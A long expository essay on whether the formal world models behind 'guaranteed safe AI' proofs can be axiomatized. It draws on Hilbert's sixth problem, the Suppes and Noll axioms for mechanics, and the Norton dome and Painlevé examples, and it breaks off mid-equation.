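# How far real-world safety properties can be axiomatized, judged by attempts to axiomatize physics

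## What a safety proof needs and what Hilbert asked of physics

Axiomatization means stating a theory as a short list of undefined terms and assumptions from which everything else in the theory follows by logic. Euclid's geometry is the oldest famous case. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked mathematicians to do the same for physics, and they have worked on it intermittently ever since. In the 2020s some AI researchers began proposing mathematical proofs that an AI system will not cause harm. Such proofs need premises about how the world behaves, so they depend on the same kind of work. Physics has the most exact laws of any science and the best-documented attempts to axiomatize them, so its record gives some idea of how far such safety proofs can reach.

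### Proofs about physical systems

Strictly speaking, a proof about a machine is a proof about a description of it. The proof shows that a certain condition holds in every situation the description allows, and this result applies to the machine itself to the extent that the description is accurate.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals that would build such theorems from three parts. The world model is a formal description of how the relevant part of the world responds to what the AI system does. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

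For example, a robot arm that works beside people might be required never to press on anything with a force above 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Written as an inequality, that requirement is the safety specification. In the world model, the moving part of the arm has a mass *m* of 2 kilograms, the motor cuts out on contact, and whatever the arm hits pushes back like a spring, with a force proportional to how deep the arm presses in. The stiffness *k* of that spring is 20,000 newtons per metre. The controller keeps the arm's speed *v* at or below 0.2 metres per second.

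Verification now takes a few lines of school physics. At the deepest point *x* of the contact, all the energy of motion, ½*mv*², has gone into the spring, which holds ½*kx*². Setting the two equal gives *x* = *v*√(*m*/*k*), and so the largest force is

*F* = *kx* = *v*√(*mk*).

With these numbers √(*mk*) is 200, so the force never exceeds 0.2 × 200 = 40 newtons. The attraction of proof over testing is that the theorem covers every permitted speed, including those nobody will ever test.

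If the arm hits a steel bracket four times as stiff, the square root of the stiffness doubles and the force reaches 80 newtons. The proof is still correct, but it covers only arms that hit less stiff objects.

A probabilistic guarantee has the same weak spot, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose the verifier shows that, if the world model is right, a violation has probability at most δ, and suppose the model has probability ε of being wrong about the actual situation. The overall probability of a violation is then at most δ + ε. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a hundred, the engineer can promise about one in a hundred, and no further work on the proof will improve that figure. (Where ε itself should come from is a harder matter, since it is a judgement about the model and not a result within it.)

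Researchers in the field know that the world model is the difficult part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its topics. The world models it covers range from probabilistic models of cause and effect to sound abstractions of physical laws, which are simplified models that never leave out a behaviour the laws permit. It acknowledges that these abstractions "remain challenging to construct".

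### Primitives, axioms, structures, interpretation

The robot-arm proof used the words "mass" and "force" without defining them. Every theory has to leave some terms undefined, because its first definition has no earlier terms to use. The undefined terms in an axiom system are called primitives, and the axioms are the assumptions that connect them with one another.

*The Foundations of Geometry* (Hilbert, 1902), the English translation of a short book from 1899, is the model for all later work of this kind. It begins with "three distinct systems of things", called points, straight lines and planes, which it leaves undefined. Relations such as lying on a line, lying between two points and being congruent are also left undefined. Twenty axioms in five groups connect these things and relations. One axiom is that two distinct points determine a straight line, and another is that exactly one of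 any three points on a line lies between the other two. The axiom of parallels is that, in a plane, exactly one line through a point outside a given line does not meet the given line.

From here on everything is deduction, so a reader could follow the next argument without ever having seen a line. If two lines *a* and *b* in a plane both fail to meet a third line *c*, then *a* and *b* cannot meet each other. If they crossed at a point *A*, two different lines would run through *A* without meeting *c*, and the axiom of parallels allows only one.

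Because the axioms don't fix what their terms mean, any collection of things for which they come out true is a structure that satisfies them, and there may be many such structures, some of them odd. For example, suppose there are only two axioms, that there are at least two points and that every point lies on at least two lines. Two people who both sit on the same two committees satisfy them, with people as points, committees as lines and membership as lying on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* describes how Hilbert used this idea. He took "point" to stand for a pair of real numbers, "line" for a set of ratios between numbers, and "lies on" for an algebraic relation between the two. The axioms of geometry then become theorems about real numbers, so any contradiction in the geometry would also be a contradiction in the theory of real numbers. He could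 use the same method to show that one axiom does not follow from the rest, by finding a structure in which the others hold and that one fails. Lobachevsky's non-Euclidean geometry is such a structure for the axiom of parallels. On this view, an axiom adds content only by ruling out structures.

The logician Gottlob Frege objected to this approach. Hilbert had written to him in December 1899 that one could replace points, lines and planes with love, law and chimney-sweep, and Pythagoras' theorem would still hold as long as the axioms did. For Frege, an axiom was a truth about a definite subject, so changing the subject changed the axiom. He also denied that consistency shows that anything exists. He pointed out that one can describe an intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent being without contradiction and still have no reason to think there is one. Modern logic adopted Hilbert's method, but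 Frege's second objection can fairly be raised about any world model, because a description of a robot arm can be consistent without matching any real arm.

The interpretation connects the terms to things, and Hilbert did not claim that logic could supply it. In the same letter, which the historian Leo Corry quotes in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*, he wrote that applying a theory to the world of appearances always takes "a certain measure of good will and tactfulness". One substitutes the smallest possible bodies for points and the longest things available, such as rays of light, for lines. For the robot arm, the interpretation includes the claim that the number the controller stores as "speed" is the speed of the arm. No theorem in the model can establish that, because the model contains only the number.

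A quarter of a century later, Hilbert and his assistants John von Neumann and Lothar Nordheim made the same distinction in quantum mechanics. The mathematician Alexander Gorban reports in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2018) that they divided a physical theory into physical axioms, analytic machinery and physical interpretation. They wanted the physical axioms to be so clear that they determine the mathematical model uniquely.

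### The sixth problem

Hilbert announced the larger plan in 1900 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, where he presented part of a list of twenty-three problems for the new century. The sixth problem grew directly out of his book on geometry. In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) asked mathematicians to axiomatize the physical sciences in which mathematics plays an important part, as he had done for geometry. He put probability theory and mechanics first.

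Hilbert included probability among the physical sciences to be axiomatized. He wanted its axioms together with a rigorous treatment of the method of mean values, which physicists use to compute the properties of a gas from averages over its molecules. Corry notes that in his 1905 lectures Hilbert also had in mind insurance and the errors of astronomical observation.

Hilbert's other concrete question was how to get from atoms to continuous matter. A gas consists of colliding molecules, but the equations engineers use for air flow successfully treat it as a continuous substance with a density and a velocity at every point. Ludwig Boltzmann had indicated how the continuous description might be derived from the molecular one by a limiting process, but had not worked out the mathematics, which Hilbert asked for. Hilbert also suggested going the other way, from axioms about continuous matter to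 the motion of rigid bodies, because he thought it important to know when two systems of axioms are equivalent.

Hilbert also advised beginning with a few axioms that cover as many phenomena as possible, then adding further axioms to reach the special theories, and proving each time that the new axioms are compatible with the old. He complained that physicists left that last step to experiment or to "a certain physical intuition". He had told Frege, more rudely, that physicists often let "sheer nonsense" into their work by adding one axiom after another without checking them against what they had already assumed. Anyone who assembles a world model from pieces written by different people for different purposes runs the same risk.

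Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability its standard axioms in 1933. Events form a family of sets that contains the certain event and is closed under the usual combinations. Each event has a nonnegative probability, the certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events add. If a shrinking sequence of events has no outcome common to all of them, their probabilities tend to zero. Shafer and Vovk (2003), in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, point out that Kolmogorov did not claim an empirical meaning for this last axiom, which matters only for infinite families of events, and adopted it because it had proved expedient.

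Deriving the behaviour of continua from that of atoms took far longer. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma presented a full derivation only in 2025, and only for one idealized gas. The page *Hilbert's sixth problem* on nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians and physicists, counts classical mechanics and the mathematics of quantum mechanics as formalized. Quantum field theory, the more fundamental successor of both, has had proposed axioms since the 1960s but lacks relevant examples that satisfy them in more than two dimensions. The sixth problem reads more like a programme than a problem, and Hilbert set no clear criteria for finishing it, as Corry observes, so there is no definite answer to whether it has been solved as a whole.

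### Axioms after experiment

Corry shows from the lecture notes that Hilbert thought geometry rested on experience. Later mathematicians often wrongly remembered him as treating mathematics as a game with meaningless signs. If they had been right, the sixth problem would be an attempt to derive physics from pure thought, and its slow progress would be no surprise. In 1891 Hilbert told students that one can no more find the properties of space by pure reflection than the law of gravitation; space, he said, "is given to me through the senses". In 1899, the year he published *Foundations of Geometry*, he called geometry an experimental science whose foundations had been confirmed so thoroughly that nobody asked for further proof.

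He meant this literally. Carl Friedrich Gauss had measured the angles of a triangle formed by three mountain peaks, and Hilbert took the result as good evidence that Euclid's geometry is true of physical space. He allowed that a future measurement might come out differently. In that case one would alter an axiom, most likely the one about parallels, and keep the logical structure of the theory. So one practical use of axioms is to show, when an experiment contradicts the theory, which assumptions could be changed and what else depends on each.

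Axioms therefore come late in a science's development. In 1905 Hilbert compared science to a building in which scientists first make comfortable rooms to wander about in, then shore up the foundations when they show signs of giving way. Geometry was ready for axioms because it was old and well worked out, but in 1899 he thought mechanics was not quite ready, since physicists were still rearranging its basic concepts. Max Born, the physicist closest to him, explained in 1922 that the axiomatic method requires stating the assumptions at the outset and checking whether any are superfluous or contradict each other, rather than laying down eternal truths.

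Kolmogorov had a similar view of his own axioms. In 1939 he agreed with the mathematician Maurice Fréchet that a formal axiomatization needs an accompanying analysis of its real meaning. According to Shafer and Vovk, he complained in 1963 that the axioms had succeeded so well as pure mathematics that many mathematicians no longer cared how probability is applied.

Hilbert's order, theory first and then axioms, is often hard for safety proofs to follow. A world model can follow it where the relevant science is mature, as it is for springs and masses. But for much of what people fear from AI systems there is no mature theory, so the axioms would have to be written before one exists.

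The robot arm example raises six questions that physics has also had to face. Do the axioms exclude anything? The general laws of motion allow both the soft surface and the steel bracket, and the proof depended on a stiffness that somebody had to measure. Do the axioms determine a single future from each starting state? Do they define the quantities people care about? The worry was injury, but the specification mentions only force. Do the levels of description connect? The spring law summarizes what an enormous number of atoms do. Does the formal text match what its writer meant? A limit of 50 newtons permits a push of 40 newtons through the point of a needle. Does the formal description fit the actual arm, which has a worn bearing and a sensor that reports a few milliseconds late?

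## Axioms for mechanics: a general frame that leaves the forces open

In 1953, J. C. C. McKinsey, A. C. Sugar and Patrick Suppes published a complete set of axioms for the mechanics of particles, which makes it possible to say exactly how much the general laws of motion exclude by themselves. The axioms exclude almost nothing until someone specifies the forces.

### Seven axioms for particles

As Muller (2009) explains in *Reflections on the revolution at Stanford*, the Stanford group defined a kind of mathematical structure, much as an algebra textbook defines a group, and anything that meets the definition counts as a system of particle mechanics. They did not begin with a formal language, including a fixed vocabulary and rules of proof, as philosophers of science at the time expected. Muller thinks the Stanford approach has largely replaced the older one, partly because it is much easier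 to carry out. McKinsey and Suppes (1953), in *Philosophy and the Axiomatic Foundations of Physics*, still refuse to call a list of postulates an axiomatization if it contains words like "observation" or "information", which belong neither to logic nor to set theory.

Under these axioms, a system has five primitives: a set of particles, a set of times, a mass for each particle, a position for each particle at each time, and the forces. The forces on a particle form a numbered list, which may be infinite. The numbers are arbitrary and only distinguish one force from another.

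Five of the seven axioms mostly say what sort of mathematical object each primitive is. There are finitely many particles, and at least one. The times form an unbroken interval of real numbers. Every mass is a positive number. Every position is a vector, which here means three coordinates, and so is every force. The sixth axiom is that the forces on a particle at any moment have a finite sum, which comes out the same in whatever order one adds them. The last axiom is that every particle has an acceleration *a* at every moment, and that its mass times this acceleration equals the sum of the forces on it:

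*ma* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …

This is Newton's second law, and it is the only axiom that looks like physics. Some of the others are there for convenience. For example, the axioms treat time as an unbroken interval because calculus needs one, although no measurement could distinguish it from an interval that contains only fractions, as Suppes (2002) points out in *Representation and Invariance of Scientific Structures*. The axioms also require an acceleration at every moment, which excludes idealized collisions between two rigid bodies, where the velocity jumps and there is no acceleration at the instant of impact. Georg Hamel had allowed for such jumps in his own axioms, but Suppes left them out for simplicity. Suppes's axioms therefore cover an arm that presses into a springy surface but not a perfectly rigid arm that hits a perfectly rigid wall.

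Newton's first law is not on the list because it follows from the second. If the forces on a particle add up to zero, its acceleration is zero, and it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. The 1953 axioms also omit the third law, that two particles act on each other with equal and opposite forces. In later versions, Suppes separated the internal forces, which the particles of a system exert on one another, from the external ones. He required the internal forces to obey the third law and to act along the line between the two particles.

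### Any smooth motion satisfies them

The axioms allow a parked car to rise from the street, trace a figure of eight in the air and park again. Suppose the car is a single particle with a mass of 1,000 kilograms, and assume only that its motion is smooth enough to have an acceleration throughout. At each moment, let force number 1 be 1,000 kilograms times the car's acceleration, and let all the other forces be zero. The forces then sum to mass times acceleration by construction, and the remaining axioms hold trivially. The flying car is therefore a system of classical particle mechanics, and the same method works for any number of particles and any masses.

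The axioms therefore exclude only motions whose acceleration is undefined. Adding the third law excludes no others, because one can count the invented force as external and set all the internal forces to zero.

Requiring every system to be isolated, with no external forces, would not close the loophole. Sant'Anna (2005), in *The definability of physical concepts*, states a theorem from the Suppes axioms that every system has the same particles, times, masses and positions as some part of an isolated system. For example, suppose friction slows a block sliding along a straight track. The block could move the same way without the track if a second block of equal mass mirrored its motion about a fixed point on the line, and each block exerted on the other exactly the force needed to account for this motion. Whenever the first block accelerates to the left, the second accelerates equally to the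 right, so the two forces are equal and opposite. They also lie along the line between the blocks, so the third law holds, and no external force acts on the pair. In three dimensions, the directions of the forces take more care, but the axioms set no limit on the number of unseen particles. In 1953, McKinsey and Suppes treated a theorem of this kind as a good reason to leave out the third law.

Any safety inspector would reject a phantom block as the explanation, based on knowledge about blocks and tracks that the axioms do not contain.

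Suppes proves that the axioms determine a system's motion once the forces are supplied. If two systems have the same particles, masses and forces, and the same positions and velocities at one moment, they have the same positions at all times. This is because the difference between their positions has zero acceleration, and both the difference and its velocity are zero at that moment, so the difference is always zero. He presents this as the classic expression of the determinism of mechanics, but the result is weaker than that suggests because it takes the force at every future moment as already known. Engineers usually know instead how a force depends on position and velocity. Extra conditions are then needed to guarantee a single future, as the philosopher John Norton's example of a ball on a specially shaped dome shows.

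Conservation of momentum (mass times velocity) is more useful, because it holds even when the forces are unknown. Internal forces come in equal and opposite pairs that cancel across the whole system, so only external forces change its total momentum. Suppes cites Arthur Compton's 1923 work on X-rays scattering from electrons, which applied conservation of momentum to the collisions without assuming anything about the size of the forces.

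Suppose the 2-kilogram robot arm, moving freely at 0.2 metres per second, hits a stationary 2-kilogram trolley that is free to roll. If the two stick together, they move off at 0.1 metres per second. If they bounce apart without losing energy, the trolley leaves at 0.2 metres per second. In every other case, for foam and steel alike, the trolley's speed lies between these values unless the collision releases stored energy. The general laws, the two masses and the claim that nothing else pushes the trolley can therefore support a limit on its speed, but not on the force during the impact, as the steel bracket example showed.

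### Whether motions determine mass and force

One could try to infer the forces from the motions. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach proposed defining mass this way. When two bodies act only on each other, he took the ratio of their masses to be the inverse of the ratio of their accelerations, so a cart that accelerates three times as fast as another has a third of its mass. Suppes (1954), in *Some Remarks on Problems and Methods in the Philosophy of Science*, found this unsatisfactory both as a definition and as a rule for measuring. In nearly any reasonable set of axioms for mechanics, mass is provably not definable from the other terms. The measuring rule also requires completely isolated bodies, which he thought made it useless.

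Herbert Simon, later known for his work in economics and artificial intelligence, followed Mach's approach in 1947. His axioms had only particles, times and positions as primitives. He defined the masses as the numbers that make the total momentum of an isolated system constant.

The reply relies on a method that the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa introduced. One shows that a term cannot be defined from the others by finding two structures that satisfy all the axioms and agree on everything except that term. If a definition existed, agreement on the other terms would force agreement on this one. For mass, a single particle at rest with no forces on it is enough, because it satisfies the axioms whether its mass is 1 kilogram or 5.

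Sant'Anna reports the same result for internal forces. For example, three particles can sit at rest in a row while neighbours attract each other with a force of 10 newtons and the two outer particles repel each other with 10 newtons. The left particle is pulled right and pushed left equally, the right particle is subject to the reverse, and the middle one is pulled equally from both sides. The particles would also stay at rest if every force were 10,000 newtons, or zero. Toughened glass has similar hidden forces. Its surface is under compression and its interior under tension, but the pane stays as still as an ordinary one until it shatters.

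Simon answered in later papers that exceptional cases like the resting particle do little harm, and that science can manage with a definition that works for almost all motions. That seems reasonable for mass, since the motions of interacting bodies usually determine their mass ratios. But with five or more particles, the motions never determine all the internal forces. Five particles form ten pairs and so have ten internal forces, while their motions give at most nine independent conditions. Each particle contributes three equations, which makes fifteen, but six of these only repeat the balance of the total force and of the total turning effect.

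A different shortcut is to define the total force on a particle as its mass times its acceleration and drop force as a primitive. Suppes objected, in a passage that Sant'Anna quotes, that the system could then no longer define internal and external forces separately. That loss matters when the arm traps a hand against a wall. If the arm presses with 400 newtons, the wall presses back with 400, so the total force on the hand is zero and the hand doesn't accelerate. Under a safety specification written in terms of total force, this would count as harmless.

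Definability results also depend on how one sets up the formalism. Sant'Anna uses Padoa's method to show that time is dispensable in these axioms. Position is a function of time, so anyone who knows the position function already has the set of times.

### Truesdell's complaint

Clifford Truesdell edited the journal in which the 1953 axioms appeared, but he objected to how they treated forces. He approached them from continuum mechanics, which treats solids and fluids as filling space without gaps. Ball and James (2002), in *The Scientific Life and Influence of Clifford Ambrose Truesdell III*, rank him as the pre-eminent figure in that field in the decades after the Second World War. Suppes (1974), in *The Axiomatic Method in the Empirical Sciences*, recalls that Truesdell felt that treating forces as triples of numbers that one can add gave no deep insight into what forces physically are.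 "In this judgment I think he was right", Suppes wrote, though he denied that it made the axioms wrong. The aim had been to state all the mathematical assumptions of particle mechanics explicitly, which physicists' own postulates often failed to do.

Suppes thought mechanics still lacked an account of force built from primitives as simple as those of geometry. He describes an attempt by David Krantz based on a classroom device. Strings run from a small ring over pulleys at the edge of a table, with weights on their ends, and the experimenter checks whether the ring stays at rest. Krantz's basic notions are which arrangements leave the ring at rest, how to combine two arrangements, and how to multiply all the weights in an arrangement by a number. Suppes judged this an improvement, but it deals mainly with forces in equilibrium, and he listed an elementary axiomatization of force as an open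 problem.

Truesdell criticized Suppes's followers more harshly in "Suppesian Stews", an essay of the early 1980s collected in *An Idiot's Fugitive Essays on Science*. One of them, Wolfgang Stegmüller, had proposed as a first approximation that a physical theory consists of a mathematical definition, its possible models and a set of intended applications. Truesdell applied this definition to Euclidean geometry and found that it fit. He also disputed that Newton's own applications were about particles, since the planets and the tides involve bodies with definite shapes, such as spheres and spheroids. In one section title, he sarcastically credits the school with the "discovery" that mechanics also rests on "special laws", meaning the laws for particular forces and materials.

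The essay is rude throughout, but the flying car supports the last point, that an engineer learns very little about any particular machine from a general frame for forces. Truesdell thought the remedy was to axiomatize more of mechanics, and he pointed to someone who had done so.

### Noll's axioms for continuous bodies

Starting in 1957, the mathematician Walter Noll developed axioms for bodies that can bend, flow and break up into parts. He defined a body as a collection of material in which every part has a mass. Separate bodies exert forces on each other, and the force on two parts together is the sum of the forces on each. His central axiom is that the forces exerted on any part of a body by everything outside that part sum to zero, with inertia included as the force −*ma*. The torques on each part must also sum to zero.

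The third law, which Suppes had to add or leave out, follows from these axioms. For two separate bodies *B* and *C*, the balance for *B* means that the force on *B* from *C* and the force on *B* from everything outside the pair sum to zero. The same holds for *C* with the roles swapped, so all four forces sum to zero. The two outside forces make up the total force on the combined body, which is zero by the balance for that body. The force on *B* from *C* and the force on *C* from *B* therefore sum to zero, so they are equal and opposite.

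Applying the balances to smaller and smaller parts of a material gives five equations at every point, one for mass, three for momentum (one per direction) and one for energy. These equations have fifteen unknowns: the density, three components of velocity, the temperature, the internal energy, three components of heat flow and six components of stress (the internal force per unit area). The general laws of continuum mechanics are therefore ten equations short of describing any material.

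The missing ten equations are constitutive relations, measured laws for a particular material or contact that general mechanics doesn't specify. Elasticity relates stress to deformation, viscosity relates it to the rate of flow, and a conduction law relates heat flow to differences in temperature. The stiffness *k* in the robot arm's proof was a very simple constitutive relation. A rubber pad and a steel bracket satisfy the same five balance equations, so only the other ten explain why one causes a harmless bump and the other a broken finger. Someone has to measure these relations for each material, and often again after the material has aged or got wet. The braking parameters in safety proofs for cars also have to be measured, because general mechanics doesn't specify them either.

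The general part of mechanics, by contrast, has been axiomatized successfully. Ketland (2023) gives axioms for the space and time of Newtonian mechanics that have only one full model, up to a relabelling of its points. *Mathematical Physics and Elementary Logic* (1990) outlines particle mechanics with a finite list of axioms in elementary logic, without set theory, and with provably the same empirical content as the usual version. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist, found that the axioms of modern mechanics also apply, with slight adaptations, to psychological and reasoning systems. But axioms general enough to cover both physical and psychological systems can't rule out much about how either behaves.

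Suppes noted in 1954 that every set of axioms for measuring mass with a balance assumed that if *x* balances *y* and *y* balances *z*, then *x* balances *z*. No actual balance behaves like this, because differences too small to tip the beam can add up to one that does. Combined with one or two similar idealizations, the assumption also implied that there are infinitely many objects to weigh, some of them indefinitely heavy.

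### What general principles can say about materials

Noll held that general principles, as well as experiments, constrain constitutive relations. Frame indifference, one of the principles he and Truesdell promoted, requires that a law for a material not depend on the observer's position or motion.

Two particles joined by a spring show how much frame indifference restricts the forces. Suppose the force on one particle could be any function of the two positions, and so of six coordinates. Shifting both particles together must not alter the law, so the force can depend only on the difference between their positions. Rotating the pair about the line through both particles leaves them where they were, so it must also leave the force unchanged, which means the force must act along that line. Any other rotation must rotate the force with the pair, so the strength of the force can depend only on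 the distance between the particles. This leaves one unknown function of a single variable. Frame indifference excludes a spring that pulls harder when it points north, but it does not determine how stiff a given spring is.

Even this principle proved hard to state. *On Objectivity and the Principle of Material Frame-Indifference* says the original statements were "somewhat loose" and led to decades of attempts to interpret the principle better, some of which involved serious misunderstandings. In one long dispute, the physicist Ingo Müller argued from the theory of gases that heat flow can depend on how fast a material spins relative to a non-rotating frame, and took this as a counterexample to the principle. Noll thought this dependence was compatible with the principle as he had meant it.

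In 1963, Bernard Coleman and Noll derived further restrictions on constitutive relations from the second law of thermodynamics. They required a relation to satisfy the second law in every process that the balance equations allow, and worked out which relations do.

Take a rigid bar that conducts heat along its length. Let θ be the absolute temperature at a point, *g* the slope of the temperature along the bar, *q* the flow of heat, *e* the energy per unit volume and *r* the heat supplied from outside. Energy balance gives

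∂*e*/∂*t* = −∂*q*/∂*x* + *r*.

The second law concerns entropy, a quantity that cannot decrease in a body cut off from its surroundings. With η for the entropy per unit volume, Coleman and Noll used the law in the form

∂η/∂*t* ≥ −∂(*q*/θ)/∂*x* + *r*/θ.

Multiplying this by θ and using the energy balance to eliminate *r* leaves

θ ∂η/∂*t* − ∂*e*/∂*t* − *qg*/θ ≥ 0.

Now suppose that the energy and the entropy of the material depend only on its temperature, and write *e*′ and η′ for how fast they change with it. The inequality becomes

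(θη′ − *e*′) ∂θ/∂*t* − *qg*/θ ≥ 0.

The argument depends on the free choice of the outside heating *r*, which lets the bar warm or cool at any rate at a given temperature and slope. If the bracket were not zero, fast enough warming or cooling would make the left side negative. So the bracket must be zero, which ties the entropy of the material to its energy. Then *qg* cannot be positive, which means that heat flows from hot to cold. Under Fourier's law of conduction, *q* = −*kg*, the conductivity *k* therefore cannot be negative.

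This exclusion is substantive, and the same procedure also rules out negative viscosity and much else. The step that lets *r* take any value can be questioned, because nobody can deliver heat at will to each point inside a solid bar. The procedure also leaves every positive conductivity possible. Copper conducts heat at about 400 watts per metre per degree, and wood at about 0.15. The second law allows both values, although the difference determines whether a pan handle burns the cook.

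### One mechanics or several

This report has so far described mechanics in terms of particles, rigid bodies and continuous materials. The philosopher Mark Wilson argued in *What Is "Classical Mechanics" Anyway?* (2013) that these are different theories with different foundations, and that textbook writers switch between them without saying so. When a problem becomes too hard to solve in one theory, physicists continue in another.

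He uses examples like a collision between billiard balls. If the balls are treated as rigid, conservation of momentum gives only one equation for the two unknown speeds after a head-on collision. The usual remedy is to add a measured number for how bouncy the collision is. Explaining that number requires letting the balls deform, which means using continuum mechanics and the elasticity of the material. The elasticity comes from forces between atoms, which physicists may model as point masses. But when two point masses meet, a force like gravity becomes infinite. The natural answer is that real particles have some size, which leads back to small extended bodies. Each description depends on another for the cases it can't handle, and none is the foundation for all the rest.

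Serious results support the opposing view, that classical mechanics is one theory with several special cases and the textbooks are merely careless. McKinsey and Suppes report a theorem by their student Ernest Adams about finite sets of particles whose distances from one another never change. Adams showed that every system in rigid-body mechanics has the same structure as some system of these sets, so in one definite sense rigid-body mechanics reduces to particle mechanics. Suppes mentions a theorem that Noll proved in 1955, by which average quantities in a large collection of molecules satisfy the equations for continuous materials under rather general conditions. Noll's axioms for forces also apply to both mass points and continuous bodies.

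These theorems show that the three kinds of mechanics share a frame. But Adams stipulates that his clusters stay rigid, and the forces that hold them together are whatever that requires, as with the flying car. His theorem therefore doesn't help when two clusters collide, which is where the problem Wilson describes begins. Truesdell, who insisted on rigorous foundations, also thought that one physical theory is rarely just a special case of another. It is more often a limiting case of a special case, and only under additional assumptions.

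A world model of the robot arm would have to combine several mechanical models. Its planner would treat the links as rigid, because that makes the path easy to compute. Predicting the force on a finger requires an elastic model of the contact, and predicting the play in a worn bearing requires a model of friction and wear, with its own measured constants. Each of the three can satisfy its axioms even if the number that one passes to the next is wrong. For instance, the planner might report the speed at the joint, and the contact model might take it for the speed at the fingertip.

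## When the laws are written down but do not settle what happens

Even after someone has measured every force and written down every constitutive relation, the resulting equations may have several solutions, no solution, or a solution that exists for only a few seconds. A safety proof about motion therefore needs further assumptions, mostly about how smoothly the forces vary and how long the motion lasts. The general laws do not supply these assumptions, so whoever builds the world model has to state and check them.

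### Existence, uniqueness and the Lipschitz condition

A typical safety theorem has the form "every solution that starts in a permitted state stays in the safe region". If the equations have no solution from some permitted state, the theorem is true for that state only because there is no solution to check, which makes it useless there. If there are several solutions, a proof that follows one of them covers only one possible outcome. If a solution exists only up to some moment, the theorem guarantees nothing after that.

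Mathematicians call equations well-posed when they have exactly one solution for each set of starting data and that solution varies continuously with the data. Continuity matters because no sensor measures a starting position exactly.

The usual way to get all this is the Lipschitz condition, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Suppose a state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*). The condition is that some fixed number *L* satisfies

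|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *y*|

for all states *x* and *y*, so that neighbouring states change at nearly the same rate. Uniqueness follows quickly. If two solutions are a distance *d* apart, the gap between them grows at a rate of at most *L* times its current size, so after a time *t* it is at most *d*e^(*Lt*). If they start in the same state, *d* is zero and the gap stays zero. Existence takes a longer argument, which builds the solution by successive approximations and uses the condition to show that they converge. If *f* is merely continuous, at least one solution still exists for a while, but there may be others.

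A unique solution doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. If the Lipschitz constant *L* is 1 per second, an initial error of one millimetre could grow to 22 metres in ten seconds.

The condition can also hold around every state even when no single *L* works for all of them. This happens when *x* changes at the rate *x*², because *L* has to increase with *x*. Starting from *x* = 1, the only solution is 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. A local Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees exactly one future, but possibly only for a short time.

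### Norton's dome

In 2003, John Norton described a frictionless dome on which a ball can sit still for any length of time and then start to move without a cause. Let *r* be the distance from the top, measured along the surface. In suitable units, a point at distance *r* lies (2/3*g*)*r*^(3/2) below the top, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The slope there is √*r*/*g*, so gravity accelerates a point-sized ball along the surface at *g* times that, and the equation of motion is

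*r*″ = √*r*.

One solution is *r* = 0 for ever. But for any time *T*, the ball can also stay at the top until *T* and then move according to

*r* = (*t* − *T*)⁴/144.

Differentiating this twice gives (*t* − *T*)²/12, and the square root of *r* is also (*t* − *T*)²/12, so the equation holds. At time *T*, the position, speed and acceleration are all zero, as they are for the motionless ball. With metres and seconds as units, the ball is 7 millimetres from the top one second after *T* and 9 metres away after six seconds. The equation doesn't fix *T*, the direction in which the ball leaves, or a probability for either.

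This is easier to understand in reverse. If someone pushes a ball up the dome at exactly the right speed, it reaches the top after a finite time and stops there. Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so the reversed motion, in which a ball at rest on top starts to slide down, is also a solution. The same argument doesn't work on a spherical dome, because a ball pushed at exactly the right speed keeps getting closer to the top but never reaches it.

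The dome satisfies all seven of the McKinsey, Sugar and Suppes axioms, since the ball has an acceleration at every moment. It doesn't contradict Suppes's uniqueness theorem, because the force depends on the ball's position. But it violates the Lipschitz condition. Between the top and a point at distance *r*, the acceleration changes by √*r*, which is 1/√*r* times the distance. That ratio is 10 at a centimetre and 1,000 at a micrometre, and it grows without limit as *r* shrinks, so no fixed *L* is large enough.

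One objection is that the dome is an inadmissible idealization, because its curvature at the top is infinite and no surface made of atoms has such a shape. The problem also disappears if the ball has any size at all. The centre of a ball of radius *R* follows a smoother path than the surface, and if *s* is the distance along that path, the equation near the top becomes *s*″ = (*g*/*R*)*s*. This meets the Lipschitz condition and describes an ordinary unstable balance. The philosopher David Malament thought that physicists had never defined "Newtonian system" precisely enough to settle whether the dome counts as one.

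The objection seems right about domes, but it does not give modellers a general rule for which idealizations to exclude. Making the Lipschitz condition an axiom would also exclude good models. The depth of water in a leaking bucket falls at a rate proportional to the square root of the depth, so the condition fails when the bucket is empty. It has to fail there for the bucket to empty at all, because staying empty is also a solution, and two different solutions can never meet under a Lipschitz condition. The failure is harmless here because it only means that nobody can work out from an empty bucket when it ran dry.

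Suppose a ball starts at rest a nanometre from the top of a dome. Near the top of a spherical dome, where the equation of motion is *r*″ = *r*, the ball takes about 21 seconds to slide a metre, and starting it a thousand times closer to the top adds another 7 seconds. On Norton's dome, it slides a metre in less than 3.5 seconds, however small its starting distance from the top.

Some guarantees still hold. By conservation of energy, a ball that leaves the top from rest passes the one-metre mark at 1.15 metres per second, whenever it leaves. A proof that covers every solution can therefore bound the ball's speed at that mark, but it can't show that the ball stays at the top.

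### A sliding rod with no solution

The French mathematician Paul Painlevé found in 1895 that the equations of motion for rigid bodies with ordinary friction sometimes have no solution. He used Coulomb's law of friction, which sets the friction on a sliding contact equal to a constant μ times the force *N* pressing the surfaces together.

Take a uniform rod with a mass of 1 kilogram whose lower tip slides along a rough table while its upper end trails behind, like a stick of chalk that someone pushes across a board. The table pushes up on the tip with the force *N*, which tends to lift it. But *N* also causes friction, and because the friction acts below the rod's centre, it turns the rod so that the tip digs in. Newton's laws combine these effects into

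*a* = *q* + *pN*, with *p* = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sinθ cosθ.

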